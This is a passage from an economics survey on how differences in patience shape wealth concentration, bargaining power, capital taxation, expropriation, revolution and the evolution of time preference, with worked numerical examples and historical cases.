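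This works only because the patient household has no equally patient rivals. If four households had a ρ of 2% and saved independently, they could each own a quarter of the capital, and r would fall to 3.4%. The less patient would again own nothing. But if the four agreed to act as one, they would limit their saving as a single owner does.

Sorger's households each choose a whole plan in advance, taking the plans of the others as fixed. Pichler and Sorger (2006), in *Markov Perfect Equilibria in the Ramsey Model*, let them respond to each other as they go along, which seems more realistic when there are only a few. Their households could be countries, or powerful ethnic or regional groups. They could not solve the model by hand when the households differ in patience, so they computed the long-run result for two households:

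| β of the two households | Capital if both take r as given | Capital if both act strategically | Less patient household's share if both act strategically |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 and 0.92 | 10.4 and 0 | 5.6 and 4.1 | 42% |
| 0.94 and 0.91 | 12.1 and 0 | 7.2 and 2.6 | 26% |
| 0.95 and 0.90 | 14.2 and 0 | 8.7 and 1.1 | 12% |

The more patient household still owns more in every case. Because it limits its saving, the economy has less total capital and wages are lower, by 7.5% in the middle row, than if both households took r as given. But the less patient household now has income from capital too, and consumes about 10% more.

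The households' utility functions also matter slightly. Pichler and Sorger (2009) repeat this finding in *Wealth distribution and aggregate time-preference*. With the β values in the middle row, the patient household's capital ranged only from 6.8 to 7.4 across the utility functions they tried.

### How much each condition has to assume

The explanation based on uninsured risk assumes the least. It requires only that people cannot fully insure their wages, which is true almost everywhere. But this risk may lead very impatient people to hold only a few months' pay in savings.

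Imperfect inheritance of patience requires a slightly stronger assumption than the risk of losing wages, but it can do much more to limit concentration. Some children of patient parents are bound to be less patient, but this has to happen fairly often to prevent extreme concentration. Neither condition restrains a trust like Thellusson's, because it has no wages to lose and its founder's instructions can bind one trustee after another.

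Population growth comes next, because it prevents this outcome only if it is fast compared with the differences in patience and newcomers start with nothing. In the log-utility version, a group whose discount rate ρ is two percentage points above the lowest can own capital only if the population grows by more than 2% a year indefinitely.

Market power requires the most patient owners to be very few or to act together. This assumption is odd for families in a large country but reasonable for a model in which a handful of countries own the world's capital.

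The most demanding assumption is that people become less patient as they grow richer. It has to hold for most people, and the effect has to be strong enough to outweigh the differences in patience between them. If Fisher was right, people become more patient as they grow richer.

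## Patience as bargaining power, 1974 to 2000

In all the models so far, patient people get ahead by saving. They may also get ahead by negotiating, even if they own nothing, because they are more willing to wait for a good offer. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, worked out how much patience increases a person's share when two people have to agree on how to divide something.

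### Rubinstein's alternating offers

Two players have a pie of size 1 to divide. Player 1 proposes a division, and player 2 accepts or refuses. If he refuses, he makes the next proposal one period later, and they take turns until somebody accepts. Neither gets anything before then. Their discount factors are β₁ and β₂, and each knows the other's.

Let v₁ be the share that player 1 gets when it is her turn to propose, and v₂ the share that player 2 gets when it is his. If player 2 refuses today, he gets v₂ next period, which is worth β₂v₂ to him now. He accepts anything better than that, so player 1 offers him β₂v₂ and keeps the rest. The same reasoning applies when he proposes. Roldán (2017), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, writes this as two equations, which rearrange to

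v₁ = 1 − β₂v₂ and v₂ = 1 − β₁v₁

Putting the second into the first gives

v₁ = (1 − β₂)/(1 − β₁β₂)

If β₁ is 0.99 and β₂ is 0.95, player 1 gets 0.05/0.0595, or about 84%. She still gets about 83% if player 2 proposes first, so patience matters far more here than the first move. They agree at once, and her advantage comes from what would happen if he refused.

The equations assume that a player gets the same share on each of her turns. Rubinstein proved that no other outcome is possible if each player's plan must remain the best one after any refusal. Without that condition, player 2 could get 90% by threatening to refuse anything less for ever, even though he would gain nothing by carrying out the threat. Rasmusen (2001) tentatively credits a simpler proof to Avner Shaked and John Sutton. This proof applies the reasoning above to the largest and smallest shares that player 1 could get in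 any such equilibrium, and shows that both equal the share given by the formula.

If the players can answer each other quickly, each period is short. Over a short period 1 − β is close to ρ times the length of the period, the length cancels, and player 1's share approaches

ρ₂/(ρ₁ + ρ₂)

If one player has a discount rate (ρ) of 1% and the other has 3%, the more patient player gets 75% of the pie, whoever proposes first. Two savers with these discount rates and equal fortunes would take about 55 years to reach the same three-to-one split. Bargainers reach it at their first meeting, but repeated bargaining doesn't make the split more unequal, because the patient player gets 75% of each new pie and has no claim on what the other already owns.

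Only the ratio of the two rates matters. Players with a ρ of 0.01% and 0.03% would also divide the pie 75 to 25, although neither would much mind waiting a year. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, object that a "marginal" feature, slight impatience between offers, completely determines the outcome. They also point out that the outcome depends on how fast each side replies. If the patient player takes three days to make a counteroffer and the other takes one, her refusals cause three times as much delay, and they split the pie equally.

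The result is even more lopsided if refusing has a fixed cost, such as a day's legal fees. Rubinstein proved that player 1 gets the whole pie if her cost per period is lower than player 2's, however small the difference.

### Risk of breakdown and outside options

A player who fears that the talks will collapse behaves like an impatient one. If they may collapse at any time and leave both players with nothing, the risk raises both effective discount rates by the same amount, which makes the players more alike:

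| Yearly risk of breakdown | Effective discount rates | Patient player's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% and 3% | 75% |
| 1% | 2% and 4% | 67% |
| 5% | 6% and 8% | 57% |
| 20% | 21% and 23% | 52% |

Patience therefore gives little power in negotiations that could easily fail for other reasons.

An outside option works differently, because a player can choose when to take it. Suppose the impatient player, who expects 25% of the pie, could get 20% by dealing with somebody else. His threat to leave would not be credible, and in the simplest models he would still get 25%. If the other deal were worth 40%, he would get 40% and the patient player 60%. So a good alternative can make up for impatience. But *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (Wickelgren, 2009) shows that an outside option may hurt the player who has it. In its example, a seller could break off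 talks and sell on the spot market, which limits how a buyer who places a low value on the good can use delay.

### Wars of attrition

Rubinstein's players can propose any division, whereas players in a war of attrition have each made a demand and can only hold out or give in. The biologist John Maynard Smith analysed such contests in 1974, between animals that display at each other until one leaves.

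Suppose player 1 demands the share a₁ and player 2 demands a₂, and the demands add up to more than the whole pie. If player 2 gives in now, he gets 1 − a₁. Waiting a year costs him about ρ₂(1 − a₁), but he gains a₁ + a₂ − 1 if player 1 gives in first. In the equilibrium where both keep conceding at random, he must be indifferent between waiting and giving in. Player 1's yearly rate of conceding, λ₁, must therefore be

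λ₁ = ρ₂(1 − a₁)/(a₁ + a₂ − 1)

The rate at which the patient player concedes depends on her opponent's impatience. If both demand 75%, and the discount rate ρ is 1% for her and 3% for him, she concedes at a rate of 1.5% a year and he concedes at 0.5%. She therefore gives in first three times out of four. An impatient opponent holds out only if he has a good chance of winning soon, and he has that chance only if she concedes quickly.

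This contest would last 50 years on average. At the start, it is worth 25% of the pie to each player, the same as they would get by giving in at once, so patience gains her nothing and delay destroys half the value of the pie.

The model also has equilibria in which one player gives in immediately because the other never will. Either player can be the one who gives in, and the model does not determine which.

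### A small chance of stubbornness

Abreu and Gul add a small chance that each player is stubborn, meaning they always make the same demand and never accept less. An ordinary player can pretend to be stubborn, and the longer they hold out, the more likely it seems that the stubbornness is real.

Ordinary players still have to concede at the rates above to keep each other indifferent. But now the process must end, because at some point every ordinary player would have given in. If the chance that player 1 is stubborn is z₁, she would reach that point after −ln(z₁)/λ₁ years. If each player has a 1% chance of being stubborn, that is about 307 years for her and 921 for him.

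These dates have to coincide. If everyone knew from year 307 that player 1 was stubborn, an ordinary player 2 would give in at that moment. Player 1 would anticipate this and stop conceding shortly before, which contradicts the constant rate. The dates coincide only if player 2 concedes at the very start with a high enough probability, here about 95%. If he does not concede then, he is much more likely to be stubborn, and both players become known to be stubborn at the same time.

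The impatient player is now the one who usually gives in. The patient player expects about 73% of the pie and the impatient player expects 25%, so they lose only about 2% to delay. If the chance of stubbornness is 0.1% instead of 1%, the impatient player concedes at the start with 99% probability.

However, demanding too much weakens a player's position. If the patient player demanded 90%, λ₁ would fall, because her opponent would lose little by waiting when giving in earned him only 10%. He could then demand just under 70%, and she would give in and get little more than 30%. She avoids this by demanding 75%, because any demand above 25% then makes him the weaker side. Abreu and Gul prove that if stubborn players of many kinds exist but are very rare on both sides, the players divide the pie in inverse proportion to ρ. The split is again 75 to 25, but it no longer depends on who can make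 an offer when, as long as both can make offers often.

A reputation for stubbornness can make up for impatience. In the example with demands of 75%, an impatient player with a 22% chance of being stubborn is as strong as a patient one with a 1% chance.

Abreu and Gul concede that one could raise their own objection against them, since a little irrationality now determines the result. But they think irrationality perhaps deserves as much attention as slight impatience, because a small initial suspicion that a bargainer is stubborn can become very strong as that bargainer holds out. Their result also depends on how stubborn these bargainers are. If some would secretly settle for 80% of what they demand, the timing of offers could matter again.

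*One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining* considers a player who does not know which of two discount rates her opponent has. When stubborn players are rare, she gets almost exactly what she would get if she knew he was the more patient type, so an impatient opponent benefits from the possibility that he is patient.

### A patient player against a stream of strangers

Reputation is worth even more against opponents who play only once. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, studied a long-lived player who meets a sequence of such opponents, each of whom has seen all earlier play.

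Take an invented restaurant that gets a new customer every day. The customer orders an expensive or a cheap meal while the cook decides how much care to take. The restaurant's daily profit is:

| | Expensive meal | Cheap meal |
|---|---|---|
| Careful cooking | 2 | 0 |
| Careless cooking | 3 | 1 |

Customers order the expensive meal if they think careful cooking is at least 50% likely. Carelessness always earns the restaurant 1 more that day, so in a single meeting customers expect carelessness and order the cheap meal, and the restaurant earns 1. If it could commit to careful cooking, it would earn 2. Careful cooking is its "Stackelberg strategy", the one it would most like to commit to.

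Now suppose customers think there is a 1% chance that the restaurant is always careful. An ordinary restaurant can imitate an always-careful one by taking care every day. A customer who orders the cheap meal must think the restaurant is less than 50% likely to take care that day. When it does take care, the estimated chance that it is always careful at least doubles. Six doublings are enough to raise that chance from 1% to more than 50%, and from then on everybody orders the expensive meal. So the restaurant has at most six bad days, a fixed limit like the one in Radner's turnpike proof.

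If β is 0.99 a day, six bad days followed by a profit of 2 a day forever are worth as much as a steady 1.88 a day. If β is 0.5, they are worth only 0.03 a day, and the restaurant would do better to stay careless. Levine and Fudenberg proved more generally that, in any equilibrium, a player who might be committed gets at least an amount that approaches the Stackelberg payoff as β approaches one. Manea, in *Reputation*, contrasts this with the case where everybody is certain about the player's motives. A patient player could then get any payoff above some minimum, depending on what people expect.

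The argument works only if customers learn how the cook would have treated them. Customers who stay at home never find out, so Levine and Fudenberg had to modify the result for games that allow this. The argument is also weaker when the opponents are long-lived. Abreu and Gul cite a 1993 result by Klaus Schmidt that secures the commitment payoff against a long-lived opponent, but only for a class of games with "conflicting interests".

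### Trading early payoffs for late ones

Two long-lived partners can both gain from a difference in patience. Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, showed that such partners can reach results that two people with the same β cannot.

Suppose two partners with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95 earn 1 a year between them and can divide it as they like. If they share equally, each gets 0.5 a year. If the impatient partner instead takes everything for the first 14 years and the patient one takes everything afterwards, the deal is worth a steady 0.51 a year to the impatient partner and 0.87 to the patient one. Both prefer it to equal shares. Fujishige and Chen (2013) found that a longer horizon generally widens the range of such deals.

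The partners trade over time as in Fisher's loan market, but no court enforces their deal. From year 15 the impatient partner gets nothing, so he would leave if he could earn 0.1 a year alone, even though the whole plan was worth far more to him than that at the start. Making both partners more patient does not help, because zero a year is worth nothing at any β. Lehrer and Pauzner proved that, for this reason, many deals that look good to both sides at the start cannot be sustained, however patient the partners are.

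The partners can save most of the gain by changing the terms. If the impatient partner takes everything for 12 years and 0.1 a year from then on, the deal is worth about 0.51 to him and 0.80 to the patient partner, and he can no longer do better by leaving. Where nobody can enforce a debt, a patient party may therefore have to leave the other some income forever, which the most patient household in Bewley's economy does not have to do.

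People seem to find such trades fairly easily. *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, an experiment with repeated coordination games, found that impatient players tended to get the higher payoffs first. Even a small difference in discounting made coordination failures significantly rarer, apparently because it determined who got the higher payoff first. When the difference was large, players often traded early payoffs for late ones.

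### Laboratory tests of Rubinstein's prediction

Most experimenters have imitated impatience by shrinking the money to be divided after each rejected offer. Neelin, Sonnenschein and Spiegel, in *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Theory of Bargaining*, confirmed an earlier finding that people do not split the money equally in two-round games. But Rubinstein's theory did worse in similar games with more rounds.

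Binmore and Swierzbinski (2006), in *A Little Behavioralism Can Go a Long Way*, describe a test in which the two players had discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, and chance decided who proposed next. Rubinstein's solution was 8 for player I and 2 for player II if player I was the more patient, and 4 each if player II was. Subjects first played eight games against a computer that tried to get them used to one of these divisions, then 16 against each other.

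When the theory predicted an equal division, subjects who had got used to an unequal one moved steadily towards 4 each. When it predicted 8 and 2, subjects used to equality hardly moved, and even those used to inequality stayed at around 7 and 2.5. Binmore and Swierzbinski think a minority who cling to a fair division could explain this, since tough proposals are unprofitable if enough people refuse them. In their experiments, about a tenth of subjects seemed to ignore strategy altogether. The full analysis, *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, also finds that learning, rationality and fairness all matter.

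Shrinking the sum of money as bargaining drags on tests whether people can work out the strategy, but reveals little about their own patience. In *Patience Is Power*, Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024) found only one earlier bargaining experiment that made people wait for their money. In that study, by Paola Manzini in 2001, proposers learned their opponents' measured discount factors but almost completely ignored them.

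Kim and colleagues had 348 students bargain over $50. Each refusal delayed one player's eventual payment by a week and the other's by a month, and carried a 25% chance of ending the game. The researchers assigned the delays at random and told both players, so the two groups differed only in the length of their delays.

The players with the shorter delay did significantly better, as Rubinstein's theory predicts. But the average effect was below 3.5% of the money, and about half of all first proposals were equal splits. Kim and colleagues attribute the small effect to the appeal of equal splits.

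The risk of termination probably also helps explain why patience had a small effect. If the students cared only about money and had a ρ of 30% a year, a first proposer should demand about 59% with the weekly delay and 56% with the monthly one. Without the risk, the player with the weekly delay should get about 81%. The small effect of patience is therefore not strong evidence against Rubinstein's model. The equal splits depart from the model more clearly, because either kind of first proposer should have asked for more than half.

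Two further treatments are evidence against a constant ρ. When both players had to wait an extra week for any payment, the weekly players no longer had a significant advantage. When both faced weekly delays but only one had to wait the extra week, the one who had to wait did better. With a constant ρ, the extra week should have made no difference. Kim and colleagues conclude that people are especially impatient for money they could have today, and that their opponents exploit this impatience.

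They also measured the patience of some of the students after the bargaining. Patience was related to the students' demands in the expected direction, but almost never significantly. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that what people believe about each other's patience is critical. In their experiment everyone could see who faced the longer delay, whereas in most negotiations people have to guess.

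## Taxation, expropriation and revolution as limits on accumulation, 1985 to 2020

A family that owns most of a country's capital could still lose it. The government can tax the capital or seize it, and if it does neither, people without capital may revolt. Economists have studied taxation most closely, and one of their best-known results is that governments should not tax capital at all in the long run.

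### Why a flat tax does not change who owns the capital

Suppose the state takes half of all income from capital, whoever earns it. Savers care about the return they keep, so the Euler equation becomes

growth rate of consumption = EIS × ((1 − tax rate) × r − ρ)

The tax lowers every saver's return by the same amount. With log utility, the wealth of a saver with a discount rate of 1% still grows 2 percentage points a year faster than that of a saver with a rate of 3%, and in Becker's economy the most patient household still ends up with all the capital. That household stops accumulating sooner, when the after-tax return equals its discount rate. If its discount rate is 2%, the pre-tax return settles at 4% instead of 2%.

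The table applies this to the earlier example of Becker's economy, where capital receives a third of output and depreciates by 5% a year. The government gives all the tax revenue to workers, and output without a tax is 100.

| Tax on capital income | Interest rate | Wages | Revenue paid to workers | Workers' total income | Owner's income after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 66.7 | 0 | 66.7 | 9.5 |
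| 50% | 4% | 58.8 | 6.5 | 65.3 | 6.5 |
| 75% | 8% | 48.9 | 11.3 | 60.2 | 3.8 |

The tax leaves workers worse off even though they receive all the revenue. The owner needs 2% a year after tax to keep holding any given amount of capital, so workers get the output that remains after depreciation and that 2%. An extra machine increases the remainder as long as it produces more than 7% of its cost a year. Without a tax, the owner adds machines up to exactly that point, so a tax that makes the owner stop earlier reduces what workers get.

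These are only the long-run outcomes. Workers gain at first, because the tax raises revenue immediately while capital shrinks slowly. In 1985 Kenneth Judd took this transition into account and still found that the tax should eventually be zero. Straub and Werning (2020) restate his proof in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation*. In Judd's model, workers spend all their income, capitalists live off their capital, and both have the same discount factor, β. The government wants capital to accumulate until one more unit yields 1/β units a year later, before tax. Capitalists keep their wealth constant only if they receive 1/β after tax. Both conditions can hold only if the tax is zero, even if the government cares only about workers.

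Chamley (1986), in *Optimal Taxation of Capital Income in General Equilibrium with Infinite Lives*, reached the same conclusion for households that differ from one another and live forever. His result depends on society and private households discounting the future at the same rate in the long run.

### Where the zero-tax result fails

Judd assumed that the best plan leads to a steady state in which everybody consumes something, and that the shadow prices in the government's calculation also converge. Straub and Werning showed that these assumptions often fail in his model.

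The case of log utility is the easiest to follow. Capitalists save a fixed share s of their wealth. The government cannot borrow or invest, so to get one more unit of capital next year it must leave the capitalists 1/s units today, and they consume the difference. Let R* be what a unit of capital returns before tax, including the unit itself, and R what it returns after tax. It pays the government to leave capitalists more until βsR* = 1. The capitalists' wealth is constant when sR = 1. Together these give

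R = βR*

With a β of 0.95, the state should therefore take 5% of capitalists' wealth every year, which is about half of their return.

If the EIS is below 1, the government does best to promise taxes that rise over time. Capitalists who expect heavy taxes later consume less now, and their extra saving raises wages in the meantime. In one of Straub and Werning's examples, with an EIS of 0.8, the tax reaches about 85% of all wealth each year after roughly two centuries. By then hardly any capital is left, and workers' consumption is falling towards zero. Few governments would want to keep such a promise when the time came, and Straub and Werning accept that a government free to reconsider might tax less.

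If the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is above 1, the optimal tax on capital does go to zero, but it can take centuries to fall below 1% of wealth, and a 1% tax still takes a quarter of a 4% return. In *Why the Optimal Long-Run Tax Rate on Capital is Zero…or Very High*, Sanchirico (2020) traces the disagreement to Judd's unstated assumption about how saving responds to taxes.

The main reply is *Optimal Capital Taxation Revisited* (Chari, Nicolini and Teles, 2018). The paper assumes that the government can use taxes that most rich countries already have, including those on consumption and dividends, and must keep earlier promises about the value of people's wealth. If people also have the preferences that macroeconomists normally assume, the government should never tax capital. But if two groups have different preferences and the government has to tax both at the same rates, it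 may be best to discourage or encourage saving.

The theorists disagree about how high a flat tax should be, but they agree on its effect on ownership. Under any flat tax that leaves some capital in private hands, the most patient people own that capital.

### How a progressive tax holds a spread of wealth in place

Under a progressive income tax, the rate rises with income, so each household has its own after-tax return. Sarte (1997), in *Progressive taxation and income inequality in dynamic competitive equilibrium*, showed that households with different levels of patience can then keep different incomes permanently, without one of them taking over. Koyuncu and Turnovsky (2016), in *The Dynamics of Growth and Income Inequality under Progressive Taxation*, explain that the tax breaks the link between r and the lowest ρ. In an economy that is not growing, a household stops accumulating when

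(1 − marginal tax rate) × r = ρ

where the marginal tax rate is the rate on the last pound of income. At a return of 5%, an owner with a ρ of 2% stops when the marginal rate reaches 60%, and an owner with a ρ of 3% stops when it reaches 40%. If either became richer, the marginal rate would rise and the owner would start to run down the extra wealth. Epstein got the same stability by assuming that people grow less patient as they consume more, but here the tax schedule does the work.

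How unequal the two owners are depends on how steep the schedule is. Li and Sarte (2001), in *Growth Effects of Progressive Taxes*, use one in which the average tax rate is proportional to (y/Y)^φ, where y is the household's income and Y is average income. The marginal rate is then 1 + φ times the average rate. Marginal rates of 60% and 40% differ by a factor of 1.5, so the two incomes must differ by a factor of 1.5^(1/φ):

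| φ | Average tax rates of the two owners | Income of the more patient owner, as a multiple of the other's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% and 20% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 40% and 27% | 2.3 |
| 0.25 | 48% and 32% | 5.1 |
| 0.1 | 55% and 36% | 58 |

In the table, r stays at 5% and the general level of the tax adjusts. As φ approaches zero, the tax schedule becomes flat and the ratio grows without limit.

Real income taxes are flat above the top threshold. Suppose the top rate is 45% and the most patient owners, with a ρ of 2%, are rich enough to pay it. They accumulate until r falls to about 3.6%. An owner with a ρ of 3% then keeps capital only if his marginal rate is below about 17.5%, so he might own very little. Thresholds also have to rise with average incomes, as Li and Sarte's do, or growth will eventually push everyone into the top bracket and make the whole tax flat.

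A less patient household whose wages alone put it in too high a tax bracket will own no capital. In *On the role of progressive taxation in a Ramsey model with heterogeneous households*, Bosi and Seegmuller (2010) found steady states under progressive taxes in which only the most patient hold capital. Sorger, by contrast, found infinitely many steady states in which every household owns some. This can happen because the marginal rate is constant within a bracket, so a household may be content with any amount of wealth that keeps it there. The amount it ends up with then depends on its initial wealth.

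Progressive taxes can also slow growth. Li and Sarte show this in a model of an economy like that of the United States, with 15 groups whose β ranges from 0.95 to 0.99. A more progressive tax discourages the patient households that do most of the saving. Koyuncu and Turnovsky find a similar trade-off in a model where people also choose how much to work and the rich work less. In Sarte's model, incomes can even be more unequal under a more progressive tax.

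A government could also exempt ordinary fortunes and tax only the large ones. *Optimal Progressive Capital Income Taxes in the Infinite Horizon Model* (Saez 2013) studies such a tax, which shrinks each large fortune until it reaches the exemption threshold. If the EIS is not too large and enough people start out extremely rich, the best threshold is finite, so no fortune stays above it forever. But owners can move their capital abroad before then, which is one reason some writers on automation want a global tax.

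### A yearly risk of confiscation

Confiscation differs from a tax because it may never happen, but takes everything if it does. If the chance of it is h a year, an owner with discount rate ρ has an effective discount rate of ρ + h. In the example with discount rates of 1% and 3%, a 1% annual chance of seizure makes the two groups spend 2% and 4% of their wealth a year. Each group also loses about 1% of its wealth a year to actual seizures. Both groups' wealth grows more slowly, but the more patient group's still grows 2 percentage points a year faster.

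An equal risk therefore does not stop the patient as a group from pulling ahead, but it matters much more for a single family or trust. With a 1% yearly risk, only one fortune in ten would last the 230 years that the patient group needed to own half the wealth.

The result changes if larger fortunes are more likely to be seized. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.1% for every £1 million owned, and the return is fixed at 5%. An owner with a ρ of 3% stops accumulating at £20 million, where the risk is 2%, and an owner with a ρ of 1% stops at £40 million, where it is 4%. Both would really stop earlier, because they would realise that their own saving raises the risk. The more patient owner ends up only twice as rich, and keeps his £40 million for an average of only 25 years before it is seized.

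But the risk of expropriation may fall as wealth rises, since rich people can pay for lawyers, soldiers or political influence. In that case, the risk widens the gap between rich and poor.

### The Templars and the English monasteries

The Knights Templar, a military order founded around 1119, built up estates and a banking business across Europe for almost two centuries. In October 1307, Philip IV of France, who was badly short of money, ordered the arrest of every Templar in his kingdom on charges of heresy. Pope Clement V abolished the order in 1312 and gave its property to a rival order, the Hospitallers, who then had to pay the French crown 200,000 livres to settle its claims. Historians still argue over whether Philip believed the charges.

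English kings worried for centuries about land passing to the Church, because abbeys could hold it indefinitely and seldom sold it. Edward I restricted gifts of land to the Church in the Statute of Mortmain of 1279. Henry VIII closed about 800 religious houses between 1536 and 1540, including St Augustine's Abbey in Canterbury, which had lasted for 940 years.

Philip IV and Henry VIII both went after rich institutions that had few armed defenders at home, which fits the idea that wealth attracts seizure. But Henry began with the houses that had incomes below £200 a year, probably because they were easier to close, and the Hospitallers, who were also rich, gained from the fall of the Templars. Two famous seizures are also weak evidence of how common seizures were, since historians rarely write about the abbeys that kings left alone. St Augustine's lost everything at once, unlike Thellusson's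 trust, but if its risk of seizure was 0.1% a year, the monks had no reason to plan differently because of it.

### Olson's patient ruler

Henry VIII sold or gave away more than half of the monastic land before he died in 1547, largely to pay for wars. The usual price was about twenty times the yearly rent. By selling at that price, he gave up rent worth 5% of the price every year forever, so his effective discount rate was presumably above 5%.

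In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson based a theory on the ruler's discount rate. He compared a roving bandit, who takes everything and moves on, with a stationary bandit, who stays and robs the same people every year. The stationary bandit does better by taking only a part, because his victims then have a reason to produce more. He may also protect them from other bandits. Olson's example was Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s whose subjects apparently wanted him to stay.

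A stationary bandit who expects to lose power soon behaves like a roving one. Suppose capital yields 5% a year and the ruler taxes the yield at 40%, so he collects 2% of the capital's value each year. If his discount rate ρ is 1% and his yearly chance of losing power is 1%, this income is worth 0.02/(0.01 + 0.01) = 1 times the value of the capital. If his chance of losing power is 10%, it is worth about 18% of the capital's value. He then gains by seizing the capital unless the seizure destroys more than about 82% of its value.

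Clague, Keefer, Knack and Olson (1996) found some support for this. Where an autocrat had been in power longer, people kept more of their money in banks and less in cash, which suggests they felt safer from seizure. But the causation could run the other way, because a ruler who leaves property alone may last longer.

There are also clear exceptions. Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire for 32 years, seized foreign-owned businesses after only eight. A ruler who plans to stay has a reason to weaken anyone rich enough to replace him, so his patience may endanger the largest fortunes. Moselle and Polak (2001), in *A Model of a Predatory State*, showed that people can be worse off under an organised predator than with no state, because he may be better at taking things from them.

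A ruler who permanently takes 40% of the return on capital has much the same income as someone who owns 40% of the capital. If he is more patient than his subjects, he is more like the most patient household than a limit on that household's accumulation.

### The threat of revolt

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson modelled a country where a rich minority holds power. The poor can organise a revolution only at certain times, such as during a slump or after a lost war. A revolution would give them everything the rich own, except what the fighting destroys.

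The rich can try to buy them off, but the poor know that the payments will stop once the danger has passed. In an invented example, total income is 100 a year and the poor get 60 of it. A successful revolution would leave them with 75 a year for ever. The rich can hand over at most 30 in any one year, and do so only when revolution is possible, which has a chance of q each year. In a dangerous year, accepting the payment is worth as much to the poor as a steady yearly income of

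60 + 30 × ((1 − β) + βq)

If β is 0.97 and q is 10%, this comes to about 64. The poor prefer the 75 they would get from a revolution, so they revolt. If the rich give them the vote instead, the poor can tax the rich in calm years too. A permanent transfer of 20 a year would give the poor 80, enough to prevent a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson's main example is Britain, where the prime minister, Earl Grey, defended the Reform Act of 1832 as a way to avoid revolution.

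Frequent danger makes it easier for the rich to keep power. If q is 60%, the occasional payments are worth about 78, and the poor accept them without getting the vote. Impatience among the poor also helps the rich keep power. If β is 0.5 and q is 10%, the offer is worth 76.5, most of which comes from this year's payment. So patient people are harder to buy off, even if they own no capital.

The rich can also use force. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that democracy is most likely when inequality is moderate. When inequality is low, the poor have little reason to revolt, and when it is very high, the rich would lose so much under democracy that they choose repression. An economy close to Becker's steady state might therefore be more likely to end in repression than in reform.

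Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, found that European governments between 1820 and 1938 were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events in neighbouring countries, which fits the theory well. The theory fits later transitions to democracy less well, since Haggard and Kaufman (2012) found that pressure from below over inequality played the expected part in only a little more than half of those between 1980 and 2000. Ansell and Samuels (2014) think that newly rich groups often pushed for democracy to protect their own property from the state.

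It is also unclear how much democracy redistributes. Acemoglu and Robinson, with Suresh Naidu and Pascual Restrepo, found in 2015 that democracies collect more tax as a share of output, but found no robust effect on inequality. Acemoglu and Robinson's original theory assumes a flat tax that funds equal payments to everybody. Such a tax raises the incomes of the poor but would leave all the capital with the most patient.

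### War, revolution and plague

Steeply progressive taxes seem to have come more from war than from the spread of voting rights. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied twenty countries over two centuries and found that top tax rates rose most where governments had conscripted mass armies. Voters thought the rich should pay more tax because poor men had been made to fight.

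In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argues more broadly that nearly all large reductions in inequality since the Stone Age have come from mass-mobilisation war, violent revolution, the collapse of states or deadly epidemics. In Japan the top 1% received 19.9% of all income in 1938 and 6.4% in 1945, after wartime controls, inflation and bombing. The communist revolutions in Russia and China took land and businesses from their owners, often by killing them. After the Black Death, labour became scarce and wages rose. In north-western Italy, the richest tenth owned about 60% of the wealth around 1300 and less than half by 1450.

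Later epidemics did not always reduce inequality. The plague of 1630 killed perhaps a third of the people in northern Italy, but inequality hardly fell. Guido Alfani, who collected much of the Italian evidence, thinks one reason is that rich families had learned to tie up their estates so that heirs could not divide them.

Daniel Waldenström disputes Scheidel's account of the twentieth century in *Richer and More Equal* (2024). By his estimates, wealth became more equal mainly because ordinary people acquired houses and pensions, and much less because wars and taxes destroyed the largest fortunes. The levelling also continued for decades after 1945. Scheidel could reply that the wars made the post-war reforms possible, but this reply makes his claim harder to test, since almost every reform of the period came after a war.

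Violence also takes wealth from the rich whether or not they are patient. In Becker's model, a war that destroys half the capital changes nothing in the long run, because the most patient household rebuilds it. If the patient group's wealth grows 2% a year faster than everyone else's, even shocks that take two thirds of it and spare everyone else would have to recur about every 55 years to keep the group's share from rising. By Scheidel's account, about four centuries passed in western Europe between the time the Black Death stopped reducing inequality and the First World War.

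## How natural selection sets time preference, 1930 to 2016

Natural selection might explain how patient people are, if children tend to resemble their parents in patience and patience affects how many children people raise. The resemblance need not be genetic. Biologists and economists have tried to calculate which discount rate would then become common, and most have arrived at a few per cent a year.

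### A birth as a loan

In *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), the biologist R. A. Fisher (no relation to Irving Fisher) compared births to loans. In his comparison, a newborn receives life as a loan and repays it by having children. The population's growth rate is the interest rate at which these repayments are worth exactly as much as the loan. Collins (2013) quotes the passage in *Fisher on the evolution of time preference*.

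Suppose the average newborn girl will have 0.6 daughters at age 20 and 0.6 at age 30, after allowing for girls who die young. The growth rate m then solves

0.6e^(−20m) + 0.6e^(−30m) = 1

which gives about 0.73% a year. In this population, a daughter born when her mother is 20 adds about 8% more to the mother's share of later generations than one born when she is 30, because everyone else's descendants multiply in the meantime. Waiting therefore has a cost, and it equals the growth rate.

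R. A. Fisher noticed that population growth rates fell short of interest rates, even in thinly settled countries. A shrinking population would imply a negative interest rate, which he supposed did not occur in commerce.

### The saving rate that supports the most descendants

In Hansson and Stuart's *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (1990), each generation decides how much to consume and how much to leave to the next. Selection favours the lineage that can support the most descendants, which limits how much the favoured lineage saves.

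Here is an invented example in which every lineage grows by 2% a year. Capital receives a third of output and depreciates by 5% a year, and each lineage uses only its own capital. The lineages differ in the lowest return for which they are willing to save:

| Lowest return the lineage accepts | Capital per person (2% case = 100) | Consumption per person (2% case = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 166 | 95 |
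| 1% | 126 | 99 |
| 2% | 100 | 100 |
| 4% | 69 | 98 |
| 10% | 32 | 87 |

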